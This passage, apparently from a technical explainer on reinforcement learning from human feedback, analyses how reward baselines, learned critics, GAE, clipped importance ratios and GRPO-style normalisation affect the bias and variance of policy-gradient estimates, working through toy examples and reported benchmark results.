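For a response of 500 tokens, this removes 124,750 of the 250,000 pairs. The pairs that link a token to later KL terms have to stay, because an early token affects which tokens the policy is likely to produce later. The sum in brackets is often called the reward-to-go. Williams already suggested crediting outputs only with later rewards, by treating an episode of k steps as k overlapping problems, but left out the details.

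For example, at the mixed policy with β = 1, the two tokens of response C have rewards of −0.560 and 1.461. The response-level estimate multiplies both tokens' scores by the total, 0.901. The token-level form also multiplies the first token's score by 0.901, but it multiplies the second's by 1.461, because the first token's KL term is already fixed when the policy chooses the second. The reward itself arrives at the end, so it counts towards the multiplier for every token. In RLHF, the token-level form therefore removes some noise from the KL terms and none from the reward.

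With token-level weights, the baselines should also be token-level, and Tang and Munos note that useful ones are difficult to compute. For complete responses, it is easy to average over other responses to the same prompt, but partial responses soon diverge and no longer share a starting point. A learned critic avoids this problem.

### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

Subtracting a baseline b from R changes the average of the estimate by −E[b ∇ log π_θ(y|x)]. Suppose that, given the prompt, b is independent of the response y. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so for each prompt

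E[b ∇ log π_θ(y|x) | x] = E[b | x] × E[∇ log π_θ(y|x) | x] = E[b | x] × 0 = 0

The baseline can depend on the prompt or on earlier training, and it can be random. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that it can also use the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, which is the basis of leave-one-out averages. In the token-level form, the baseline for token t can also depend on the tokens before it, because s_t averages to zero given those tokens. But a baseline cannot depend freely on the response or token whose score it multiplies. In the extreme case b = R(x, y), every advantage is zero and the policy never changes.

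With a baseline of 0.5 in the toy example, the weights on the scores of A, B and C change from 0, 1 and 2 to −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The average for A's logit was

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × (−1.2) = −0.3

and is now

0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.3

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the baseline as a control variate, a standard statistical tool for estimating averages from samples. The method subtracts a quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the quantity of interest, which cancels much of the noise. Here the control variate is b times the score, and its average is zero.

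A baseline matters a great deal because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every toy reward does not change the gradient. Without a baseline, however, sampling A then gives the estimate (40, −30, −10), which pushes the policy strongly towards A, the worst response. Other samples cancel this push only on average. The total variance of a one-sample estimate, meaning the sum of the variances of its three entries, rises from 0.627 to about 5,500. If the baseline also rises by 100, the estimates and their variance stay the same.

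The choice of baseline can also change which policy a run reaches after a finite number of steps, even though it doesn't change the average update. Williams considers a unit with two possible outputs, both with positive rewards. With no baseline, every update makes the output just produced more likely, so training is a random walk that tends towards the better output but can end at the worse one. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better output more likely, because producing the worse one now gives a negative weight.

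### The baseline with the least variance

Write s for the score and ||s||² for its squared length, the sum of its squared entries. The total variance of a one-sample estimate is

V(b) = E[(R − b)² ||s||²] − ||∇J||²

The baseline does not affect ∇J, so minimising V means minimising the average of (R − b)² ||s||². For one prompt and a constant b, setting the derivative to zero gives

−2 E[(R − b) ||s||²] = 0

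b* = E[R ||s||²] / E[||s||²]

This is an average of the rewards, with each response weighted by its probability times the squared length of its score. The formula follows from the condition that *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) derives for problems with a single immediate reward. Greensmith and colleagues derived the optimal baseline for a more general setting and showed that the average reward can be a worse choice.

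In the toy example at the start of training, E[||s||²] is 0.54 and E[R ||s||²] is 0.51, so b* = 0.944, while the expected reward is only 0.5.

| Baseline | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.627 |
| Expected reward, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.252 |
| Optimal, 0.944 | −0.944 | 0.056 | 1.056 | 0.145 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.747 |

Using the expected reward reduces the variance as much as sampling two and a half times as many responses would, and the optimal baseline as much as sampling 4.3 times as many. A baseline of 2 is worse than none. Greensmith and colleagues show that the extra variance from a suboptimal baseline is a weighted squared distance from the optimal one, which in this case is

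V(b) = V(b*) + (b − b*)² E[||s||²]

Any baseline between 0 and 1.889, twice the optimum, therefore improves on having none. A rough baseline is usually good enough.

The optimal baseline b* lies above the expected reward because rare responses have long score vectors. Response A makes up 60% of the samples but gets 29% of the weight in b*, while C makes up 10% of the samples and gets 23% of the weight. With two possible outputs, the formula weights each output's reward by the other output's probability, a result Weaver and Tao credit to Dayan. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is 0.1, but the best baseline is 0.9. With one logit per answer, the gradient estimate has a variance of 0.146 with no baseline and 0.115 with the expected reward as the baseline. With a baseline of 0.9 the variance is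 zero, because either answer gives exactly the true gradient.

Why, then, does nearly everyone use the expected reward? The main reason is cost. The optimal baseline requires the length of each response's score, and training software normally adds up the gradients of a whole batch without ever forming them separately. Getting the lengths exactly would take a backward pass for each response, or for each token in a token-level version. The expected reward, by contrast, needs only rewards. The relation between the two baselines is

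b* = E[R] + Cov(R, ||s||²) / E[||s||²]

where Cov is the covariance, so they coincide when reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score. Han and Hu doubt that this holds for language models. The squared length grows with the number of tokens, and longer responses tend to earn higher rewards, so they expect the best baseline to lie above the average reward. They do not measure how far above.

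Weaver and Tao prove that, for tasks that go on indefinitely with a reward at every step, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches one. In their three-state test system, it rose from about 0.6 times the average at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost exactly the average at 0.99. Although RLHF does not discount, the theorem does not justify using the expected reward as its baseline, because each response ends with a single reward. Weaver and Tao themselves give the two-output formula as an example of a case where the average is not optimal.

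The evidence on how much the optimal baseline helps is mixed. Williams reported that Dayan's simulations suggested slightly faster learning than with the average reward. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra backward passes by measuring the score with respect to the logits of the next token. The score's squared length is then 1 − 2π(y) + ||π||², where π(y) is the probability of the chosen token and ||π||² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. An ordinary forward pass supplies both. (The squared lengths for the toy responses come from the same formula.) On reasoning tasks, the method with groups of four responses per prompt matched the results of groups of 32. But it also uses a different baseline at each token position, so the result does not isolate the gain from replacing the expected reward with b*.

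### Zero variance at the optimum

With a KL penalty, the right baseline can remove the noise completely once the policy reaches its optimum. Recall that π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms,

β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z

and therefore, when π_θ = π*,

R(y) = r(y) − [r(y) − β log Z] = β log Z

At the optimal policy, the KL-penalised reward is β log Z for every response. Responses with high rewards are so much more common than under the reference that the penalty offsets their higher reward. Setting the baseline b to β log Z makes every weight zero, so every sample gives a gradient estimate of zero, which is the true gradient.

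For the toy prompt at β = 1, β log Z is 0.7675. Response C has a reward of 2 and a log-ratio of 1.2325, and A has a reward of 0 and a log-ratio of −0.7675, so both have R = 0.7675. Without a baseline, each sample would still push the policy away from the optimum, by 0.7675 times its score. The next table compares the total variance at β = 1 for the three policies met so far:

| Policy | No baseline | Baseline equal to E[R] |
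|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.627 | 0.252 |
| Mixed (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.394 | 0.003 |
| Optimal (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | 0.390 | 0 |

The gap between E[R] and the optimal baseline also disappears as the policy approaches π*, because all the values of R converge to the same value. To keep the variance low, the baseline needs to track the KL-penalised reward rather than the raw reward. At the optimum the average raw reward is 1.064, and using it as the baseline leaves a variance of 0.058.

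In practice some noise always remains, because each prompt needs its own baseline and R still varies when the network only approximates π*.

### When clipped importance ratios break the rule

The proof that a baseline does not bias the gradient estimate assumes that the responses come from the current policy. Often they come from a slightly different one. Training systems may reuse a batch for several updates, or generate responses with an older copy of the model while the current one trains. Even with identical parameters, the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, corrected for this last mismatch even though they generated fresh responses for every update.

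The standard correction is importance sampling. If the responses come from a sampling policy q, one multiplies each term by the ratio w(y) = π_θ(y)/q(y), so that responses which q produces too rarely count for more. Provided q can produce everything that π_θ can, this restores the average exactly. It also keeps baselines harmless:

E_q[w(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)] = Σ_y q(y) (π_θ(y)/q(y)) ∇ log π_θ(y) = E_π[∇ log π_θ(y)] = 0

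For a whole response, w is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches multiply and a few responses can dominate the batch. Practitioners therefore limit the ratio, for example by truncating it at a maximum C. Han and Hu show that a baseline then generally changes the expected gradient, because the average of min(w, C) times the score is generally no longer zero. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c times that average to the expected gradient.

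The toy example shows how bad this can be. Let the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) generate the responses while the policy is already at (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The ratios are 0.5, 1.33 and 3, and truncating at 2 affects only C. The average weighted score is then (0.03, 0.04, −0.07). With β = 1:

| Method | Expected gradient for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Full ratios, any constant baseline | (−0.021, −0.020, 0.041) |
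| Truncated ratios, no baseline | (0.006, 0.016, −0.022) |
| Truncated ratios, baseline 0.720 | (−0.016, −0.013, 0.029) |

Without a baseline, truncation reverses the sign of every entry, and training moves away from the best response. Every R is positive here, so each sample raises the probability of its own response, and truncation weakens that effect only for C. More samples would not help, because the error is in the average.

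The baseline of 0.720 is the average of R over the responses that the reference generates. Han and Hu arrive at this choice by redefining the target as the covariance between the reward and the weighted score,

E_q[R min(w, C) s] − E_q[R] × E_q[min(w, C) s]

Adding a constant to the reward does not change this covariance, so even with truncation it does not depend on the reward's arbitrary zero point. The covariance equals the true gradient without truncation but differs from it with truncation, as the last row of the table shows. When the system applies one ratio to each whole response, a leave-one-out baseline estimates this covariance without bias.

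Many systems instead apply a separate ratio to each token, which avoids the enormous products. Even without clipping, this slightly changes the estimator's target, because it corrects for the choice of each token but not for how often the sampling policy reaches the text before it. Han and Hu show that a baseline averaged over the group is no longer enough once the system clips the token ratios. The average clipped score at each position depends on the preceding text, so its sum varies from response to response and can be correlated with the reward. To fix this, they compute that average over the whole vocabulary at each position and subtract it from the token's clipped score. This is feasible because a vocabulary, unlike the set of all responses, is small enough to sum over.

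None of this matters while the ratios stay within the limits, and in ordinary RLHF they mostly do. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and that turning it off did no harm. The ratios are more likely to fall outside the limits with long chains of reasoning and in systems that train on responses from older copies of the policy.

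## Learned value functions as baselines

When each token has its own weight, the usual baseline for a token is the average KL-penalised reward still to come, given the prompt and the text so far. In reinforcement learning, this average is called the value of the partial response. Estimating it by sampling many continuations from every position would take a lot of compute, so a critic is trained to predict it instead.

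### How a critic learns

A critic is usually initialised from the reward model and, like it, outputs scalars instead of token probabilities. One forward pass over a finished response gives a prediction V_t for every token t, based on the prompt and the tokens before t.

Training compares each prediction with the rewards that the response went on to collect. Open-source PPO code, as Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, describe it, uses the token-level rewards R_t from the gradient formula. If G_t is the sum of these rewards from token t onwards, the critic's loss on a response of T tokens is

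(1/T) Σ_t ½ (V_t − G_t)²

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) gives the loss in this form and notes that PPO adds clipping to keep it stable. A single G_t is a noisy estimate of the true value, because the same opening can lead to good and bad endings. But the mean minimises the average squared error, so with enough responses V_t approaches the true value.

For the toy prompt at the mixed policy (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) with β = 1, a perfect critic outputs 0.763 before the first token. After the token that B and C share, the remaining return is 1.272 for B (probability 0.571) and 1.461 for C (probability 0.429), so the critic outputs their expected value, 1.353.

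### From predictions to advantages

In practice a response ends with a special end-of-sequence token, and the reward arrives there. Counting that token, response C has three tokens, with rewards of −0.560, −0.539 and 2. (The end token is certain under both the policy and the reference in this example, so its log-ratio is zero.)

The temporal-difference residual of a token is its own reward plus the change in the critic's prediction:

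δ_t = R_t + V_t₊₁ − V_t

The prediction after the last token counts as zero. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine the residuals into an advantage with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_t₊₁ + λ² δ_t₊₂ + …

This estimator, known as GAE, was designed to teach simulated robots to run and stand up. Its formula also includes a discount factor, which is 1 in RLHF. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and A_t is G_t − V_t, the actual reward-to-go minus a baseline. At λ = 0, A_t is just the token's own residual.

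Suppose a badly trained critic predicts 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 before the three tokens of C:

| Token | Reward | Prediction | Residual | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.560 | 0.5 | −0.060 | 0.401 | −0.060 |
| Second | −0.539 | 1.0 | −0.039 | 0.461 | −0.039 |
| End | 2 | 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At λ = 0, both tokens that lead to the best response get negative weights. A perfect critic would predict 0.763, 1.353 and 2. The first two tokens would then get positive weights of 0.138 and 0.108 at λ = 1, and 0.030 and 0.108 at λ = 0.

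### Baseline or substitute for the reward

At λ = 1, the critic affects the advantage only through the term −V_t. This term depends only on the text before token t, so even a very inaccurate critic adds no bias to the gradient estimate, though it can add a lot of variance.

When λ is below 1, the critic's prediction V_t₊₁ also replaces some of the later rewards, and its errors no longer cancel because it depends on token t. At the first position in the toy example, the policy chooses between A's token and the token that B and C share. Their average KL-penalised rewards are 0.693 and 0.793, so the gradient should favour the shared token. With the bad critic at λ = 1, the average advantages are 0.193 and 0.293, which keeps the gap of 0.100. At λ = 0, the shared token always gets −0.060, while A's token gets 0.193 if the critic correctly predicts no further reward after it. Training then moves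 the policy towards A, the worst response, even with larger batches.

Schulman and colleagues show that setting λ below one causes bias only when the critic is inaccurate. They accept some bias to reduce the noise from everything after token t, but warn that bias can make training converge to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, argue that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias at any λ. But their algebra removes only the baseline term, V_t. The predictions that replace later rewards remain in the formula, so the critic still has to be accurate when λ is below one.

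### What a critic offers

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated a model's probability of success after each step of its answers to competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps barely changed it. A single weight for the whole response reinforces these steps in a correct solution as strongly as the decisive one, whereas a good critic gives the decisive step most of the credit. At λ = 1, the critic affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, since the average gradient is the same with any critic or none.

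A critic also needs only one response per prompt, while a group average needs several. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, work out what the repeats cost. For a batch of B responses, with m responses to each prompt and a fixed baseline, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

Σ_w/B + m Σ_b/B

where Σ_w measures how much gradients vary among responses to one prompt, and Σ_b how much the average gradient varies between prompts. The second term grows with m, so one response to each of many prompts is best. Choi and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter model with the same precomputed baselines for both allocations. Eight responses per prompt gave a higher estimated variance than one at every step, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several subjects.

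Groups can also slow training down because a group average has to wait for the slowest response.

### Why critics fail on long responses

Real critics often fall well short of this. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared critics' predictions with the results of sampled continuations, the critics often misjudged partial solutions and barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted a critic's predictions along right and wrong answers and found that the predictions for the two separated only near the end, when most of the reasoning was over.

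One cause is that the critic has to track a changing policy using one final score per response. Yuan and colleagues identify two others. A reward model learns to score only finished responses and tends to score a partial response lower the less complete it is. A critic that starts as a copy of the reward model therefore predicts rising values along a response even when the response is not improving. This makes the residuals too high, and early tokens accumulate more of them than late ones. In their PPO runs, the early tokens got the largest advantages, the responses became much shorter, and accuracy fell.

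The other cause is λ, which is commonly set to 0.95 in robotics and games. At that value, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, at a token 100 places earlier. PPO usually uses the same λ to build the critic's training targets, by adding the advantage to the critic's old prediction. For tokens early in a long response, these targets therefore come almost entirely from the critic's own predictions.

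Wang and colleagues gave up on token-level credit. Their critic sees only the prompt, predicts the probability of a correct answer, and supplies one baseline for the whole response. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average scores were:

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO, token-level critic | 1 | 44.06 | 56.44 |
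| GRPO | 8 | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| Prompt-only critic | 1 | 48.06 | 58.11 |

The lead over GRPO is small, but matching GRPO with only one response per prompt is useful. The PPO runs used λ = 1, so their poor results cannot be due to bias from substituting predictions for rewards. They are more likely due to noise from an inaccurate critic.

### Pretraining the critic and separating the two λs

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance kept the token-level critic but improved its training. Their method, VC-PPO, first freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the critic on their final rewards. During reinforcement learning, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets but keeps λ slightly below 1 for the policy's advantages.

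The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on mathematics problems with no KL penalty and tested on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With the limit doubled, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. VC-PPO had little advantage outside mathematics. At the longer limit, GRPO scored slightly higher on graduate-level science questions (49.4% to 48.8%), and the two were nearly level on programming problems.

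With a pretrained critic, the policy's λ had a large effect:

| λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

So a little bias was worth having once the critic was reasonably good. The length of the critic's pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic.

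Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same company, added a λ that depends on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

The weights in the advantage then add up to about a twentieth of the response's length. For 10,000 tokens λ is 0.998, and each advantage draws mainly on the next 500 tokens, compared with 20 at λ = 0.95. The final reward still reaches the first token with a weight of only about two in a billion. Early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic, which may be why pretraining it matters so much in the results:

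| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO | 60 |

On the same base model, GRPO scored 47 on AIME 2024 and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, scored 50. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is not all due to the critic, because VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers. Without that imitation term, VAPO scores 54. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the remaining four-point lead is about one question.

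*VAPO* also gives up one of the critic's main advantages, which is that it can be used with only one response per prompt. It samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts instead of one response to each of 8,192, and the score drops to 55 without this change. This result seems to conflict with the variance formula of Choi and colleagues, but their formula covers only the noise in a single step with a fixed baseline. *VAPO* attributes the gain to the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same problem.

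### Critics that see hidden information

A critic can use information that the policy does not have. In the Mistral AI paper *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics a reference answer or the other responses in the group. They call these critics privileged value functions.

A baseline that uses information hidden from the policy still adds no bias if that information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition because the policy chooses each token without seeing it. The other responses and their rewards also meet it because the policy samples each response independently. The response's own later tokens, its reward and a checker's later comments on it do not meet the condition.

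The proof applies only when the critic is used as a baseline, so Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1 in their main experiments. Better information either reduces an ideal critic's squared error or leaves it unchanged, but a real critic also has to learn to use that information.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks: a mixture of generated puzzles called Reasoning Gym, predicting the inputs or outputs of programs (CodeIO), and Sudoku with one cell filled per turn. The ranking is by reward during training.

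| Task | Responses per prompt | Seeds | Hidden information | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | 2 | Correct answer | Privileged critic, ordinary critic |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | 2 | Correct answer | Privileged critic, ordinary critic, group mean |
| CodeIO | 4 | 3 | The other three responses and their rewards | Privileged critic, group mean, ordinary critic |
| Sudoku | 4 | 3 | Solved grid | Privileged critic, group mean, ordinary critic |

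The gain over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku. An ordinary critic has to work out much of the solution to judge a half-filled grid, while a privileged critic can compare the grid with the answer. The CodeIO result may be more widely useful because it doesn't depend on having a reference answer.

These models are small, and their scores come from training rather than from separate tests. The critic runs used the same number of responses as the group-mean runs but two more eight-GPU machines, so the computing power was not matched.

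In a side experiment on Reasoning Gym with two seeds, lowering λ from 1 to about 0.99989 clearly improved both kinds of critic. At that setting, the final reward still reaches the first of 8,192 tokens with a weight of 0.4. Earlier comparisons of λ = 1 with λ = 0.95 did not test values just below 1.

### Mixing the critic with a group average

An ordinary critic is least reliable at the start of training, when it has seen little data. TETHER, the other method in *Le Critique*, therefore begins with a group average and brings in the critic as its predictions improve. The baseline for token t is

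b_t = (1 − ρ) × (average reward of the other responses) + ρ V_t

If the other responses have an average reward of 0.5, the critic predicts 0.8 and ρ is 0.25, the baseline is 0.575. A correct answer with a reward of 1 then gets an advantage of 0.425.

The weight ρ starts at zero. After each batch, a least-squares fit finds the ρ that would have best predicted the rewards, and a running average of these fits sets ρ for the next batch. Setting ρ from the current batch's rewards would make the baseline depend on the responses it is applied to. The fit minimises prediction error without weighting it by the squared length of the score, so it does not find the baseline with the least gradient variance.

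Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER with groups of eight on Reasoning Gym and groups of four on CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. They ran two seeds on Reasoning Gym and three on each of the other tasks. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku.

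Sudoku was also where ρ rose highest, although the ordinary critic performed worst there as the sole baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic eventually became accurate on Sudoku, but that relying on it too early had already held back the policy. TETHER avoids most of this early damage, though evidently not all of it on Sudoku.

### Reading values from the policy itself

The policy may already contain much of what a critic has to learn. In May 2026 Choi and colleagues introduced POISE, which predicts the expected reward from the policy's hidden states, the vectors the network computes at each layer. POISE fits a linear regression on averages of these vectors over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, along with three measures of the policy's uncertainty about its tokens. The policy has to compute the hidden states anyway, so the only extra model is the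 regression, which POISE refits at every step on recent responses.

Features taken from a response cannot supply that response's own baseline without biasing the gradient. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the other's hidden states. In a mathematics experiment, Choi and colleagues also tried breaking the rule:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Average over seven benchmarks |
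|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.8 |
| Features from the same response (biased) | 1 | 40.7 |
| Features from the prompt only | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO with a token-level critic | 1 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1 |

The main experiments covered six subjects, including mathematics, code and logic. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, the scores were:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
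| Leave-one-out baseline | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO with a token-level critic | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The comparison with the leave-one-out baseline is the most direct, because both methods sample two responses per prompt and differ only in the baseline. Replacing the other response's reward with a prediction gained about 1.6 points on each model.

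POISE's lead over PPO is less secure. On Qwen3-4B it comes entirely from two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.28 and PPO 13.50. PPO was slightly ahead on the other 15 taken together. POISE also gives every token in a response the same weight, so it gains nothing from token-level credit assignment. Its main advantage over a full critic is that it gets similar results without training a second large model.

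## Baselines computed from sampled rewards

Averaging the rewards of responses already sampled from the policy gives a baseline without training a second large model to predict rewards. These averages are called Monte Carlo baselines, and they differ mainly in which rewards they include. The formulas below use the KL-penalised reward R. Code that handles the KL term separately applies them to r instead.

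### Averages over many prompts

The simplest choice is the average of every reward so far in training, which Ahmadian and colleagues write as

b = (1/S) Σ_s R(x_s, y_s)

with one prompt x_s and one response y_s for each of the S steps taken so far. This moving average costs almost nothing. It adds no bias, because it uses only earlier responses. Its weakness is that every prompt gets the same number.

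That can be a serious flaw with a reward model. The loss that trains a reward model compares responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of its rewards can differ between prompts. Suppose half the training prompts behave like the toy prompt, with an average reward of 0.5, and the other half average 5. The moving average settles at 2.75. For the toy prompt at the start of training, the variance of a one-sample gradient estimate is then 1.91, about three times the variance without a baseline (0.627).

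Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, take the average over the current batch instead. Each prompt needs only one response, and the advantage is

A_i = (R_i − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation)

Unlike a long-run average, the batch mean keeps up with the policy as it changes. It includes each response's own reward, but in a batch of 1,024 responses this shrinks the expected gradient by only about 0.1%. The division scales the whole batch by the same factor, so it acts much like a change in the learning rate.

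The batch mean still gives every prompt the same baseline, so its error grows as the prompts' success rates differ more. In *BASIS*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped batches of mathematics problems by how much the model's success rate varied between problems. The squared error of the batch mean nearly doubled as the standard deviation of those rates rose from 0.21 to 0.31.

### Averages over responses to one prompt

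To get a baseline for each prompt, one can sample k responses to it and let each response be judged against the rest. The leave-one-out baseline for response i is

b_i = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

Kool and colleagues proposed this estimator in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues later applied it to RLHF under the name RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). Suppose four samples from the toy policy are A, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2. The baselines are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and the advantages are −1, −1, 0.33 and 1.67.

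GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, R̄, which is 0.75 here. The differences are −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25. This baseline includes the response's own reward, so it seems to break the independence rule. But every difference is exactly three quarters of the leave-one-out advantage, and the same holds in general. Since b_i = (kR̄ − R_i)/(k − 1),

R_i − R̄ = ((k − 1)/k) (R_i − b_i)

Using the group mean as the baseline therefore shrinks the gradient estimate by a known factor without changing its direction, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates. Han and Hu conclude that RLOO is practically the same algorithm as Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

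Averaging a few rewards gives a noisy estimate of the expected reward, and the noise passes into the gradient. Han and Hu derive exactly how much. Compared with a baseline equal to the true expected reward, the leave-one-out estimate has extra variance of

(||∇J||² + Var(R) E[||s||²]) / (k(k − 1))

where s is the score function. For the toy prompt at the start of training, the numerator is 0.378. The total variances are:

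| Responses k | No baseline | Leave-one-out | Exact expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.627 | – | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.314 | 0.315 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.078 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| 16 | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

With two responses, the leave-one-out baseline is no better than using no baseline, though this comparison favours the estimate without a baseline because the toy rewards happen to start at zero. With k = 8 responses, the leave-one-out baseline gives most of the possible gain, and larger groups help mainly because they contain more samples.

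ReMax, a method from 2023, generates one extra response greedily, taking the most probable token at each step, and uses its reward as the baseline. The greedy response depends only on the prompt and the current parameters, so this baseline adds no bias. How much it helps depends on whether the greedy response is typical. At the start of the toy example, the greedy response is A, whose reward is 0, so the extra generation does not reduce the variance. At the mixed policy (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) with β = 1, greedy decoding gives B, whose KL-penalised reward of 0.712 is close to the average of 0.763. The variance then falls from 0.394 to 0.005.

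### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

A_i = (R_i − R̄)/σ

A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero. Subtracting a baseline does not change the direction of the average gradient, but dividing by σ does, because σ differs between prompts.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p, then σ in a very large group is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by σ therefore multiplies the prompt's gradient, ∇p, by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) both show that GRPO consequently maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts rather than the average success rate. This gives very easy and very hard prompts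 more weight relative to those in between.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* adds that the result uses the true mean and standard deviation, which real groups only estimate. For small groups this matters a great deal. With k responses the expected weight is E[σ]/(p(1 − p)), which gives:

| Success rate p | Leave-one-out | Divided by σ, very large group | Divided by σ, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
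| 0.1 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 2.61 |

In the large-group limit, a prompt with a 1% success rate counts five times as much as one with a 50% rate. With eight responses per group, it counts only 1.4 times as much, because 92% of groups at the 1% rate contain no right answer and contribute nothing.

With graded rewards, dividing by σ also distorts the comparison between responses to the same prompt. In a group of two, any unequal pair of rewards becomes −1 and +1, so a gap of 0.01 between two nearly identical responses counts as much as a gap of 2. For the toy prompt, the expected update with k = 2 is (−0.24, 0.15, 0.09), while the true gradient is (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15). The division pushes B up more than C, although C has twice the reward.

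Hu and colleagues object to the division on similar grounds, and their variant for groups subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The practical harm from the distortion is less clear. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, cite earlier work as showing that dividing by the group's standard deviation biases the objective without improving results. According to Hu and colleagues, the ScaleRL study compared the two kinds of scaling in experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours and found the batch-level kind only "slightly superior". *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Standard GRPO reached an accuracy of 0.526, and Dr. GRPO reached 0.529 and 0.544 with two random seeds. The gap between the methods is about as large as the gap between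 the seeds. On this evidence, the division is hard to justify but not very harmful, at least with right-or-wrong rewards.

### The 2024 comparison with PPO

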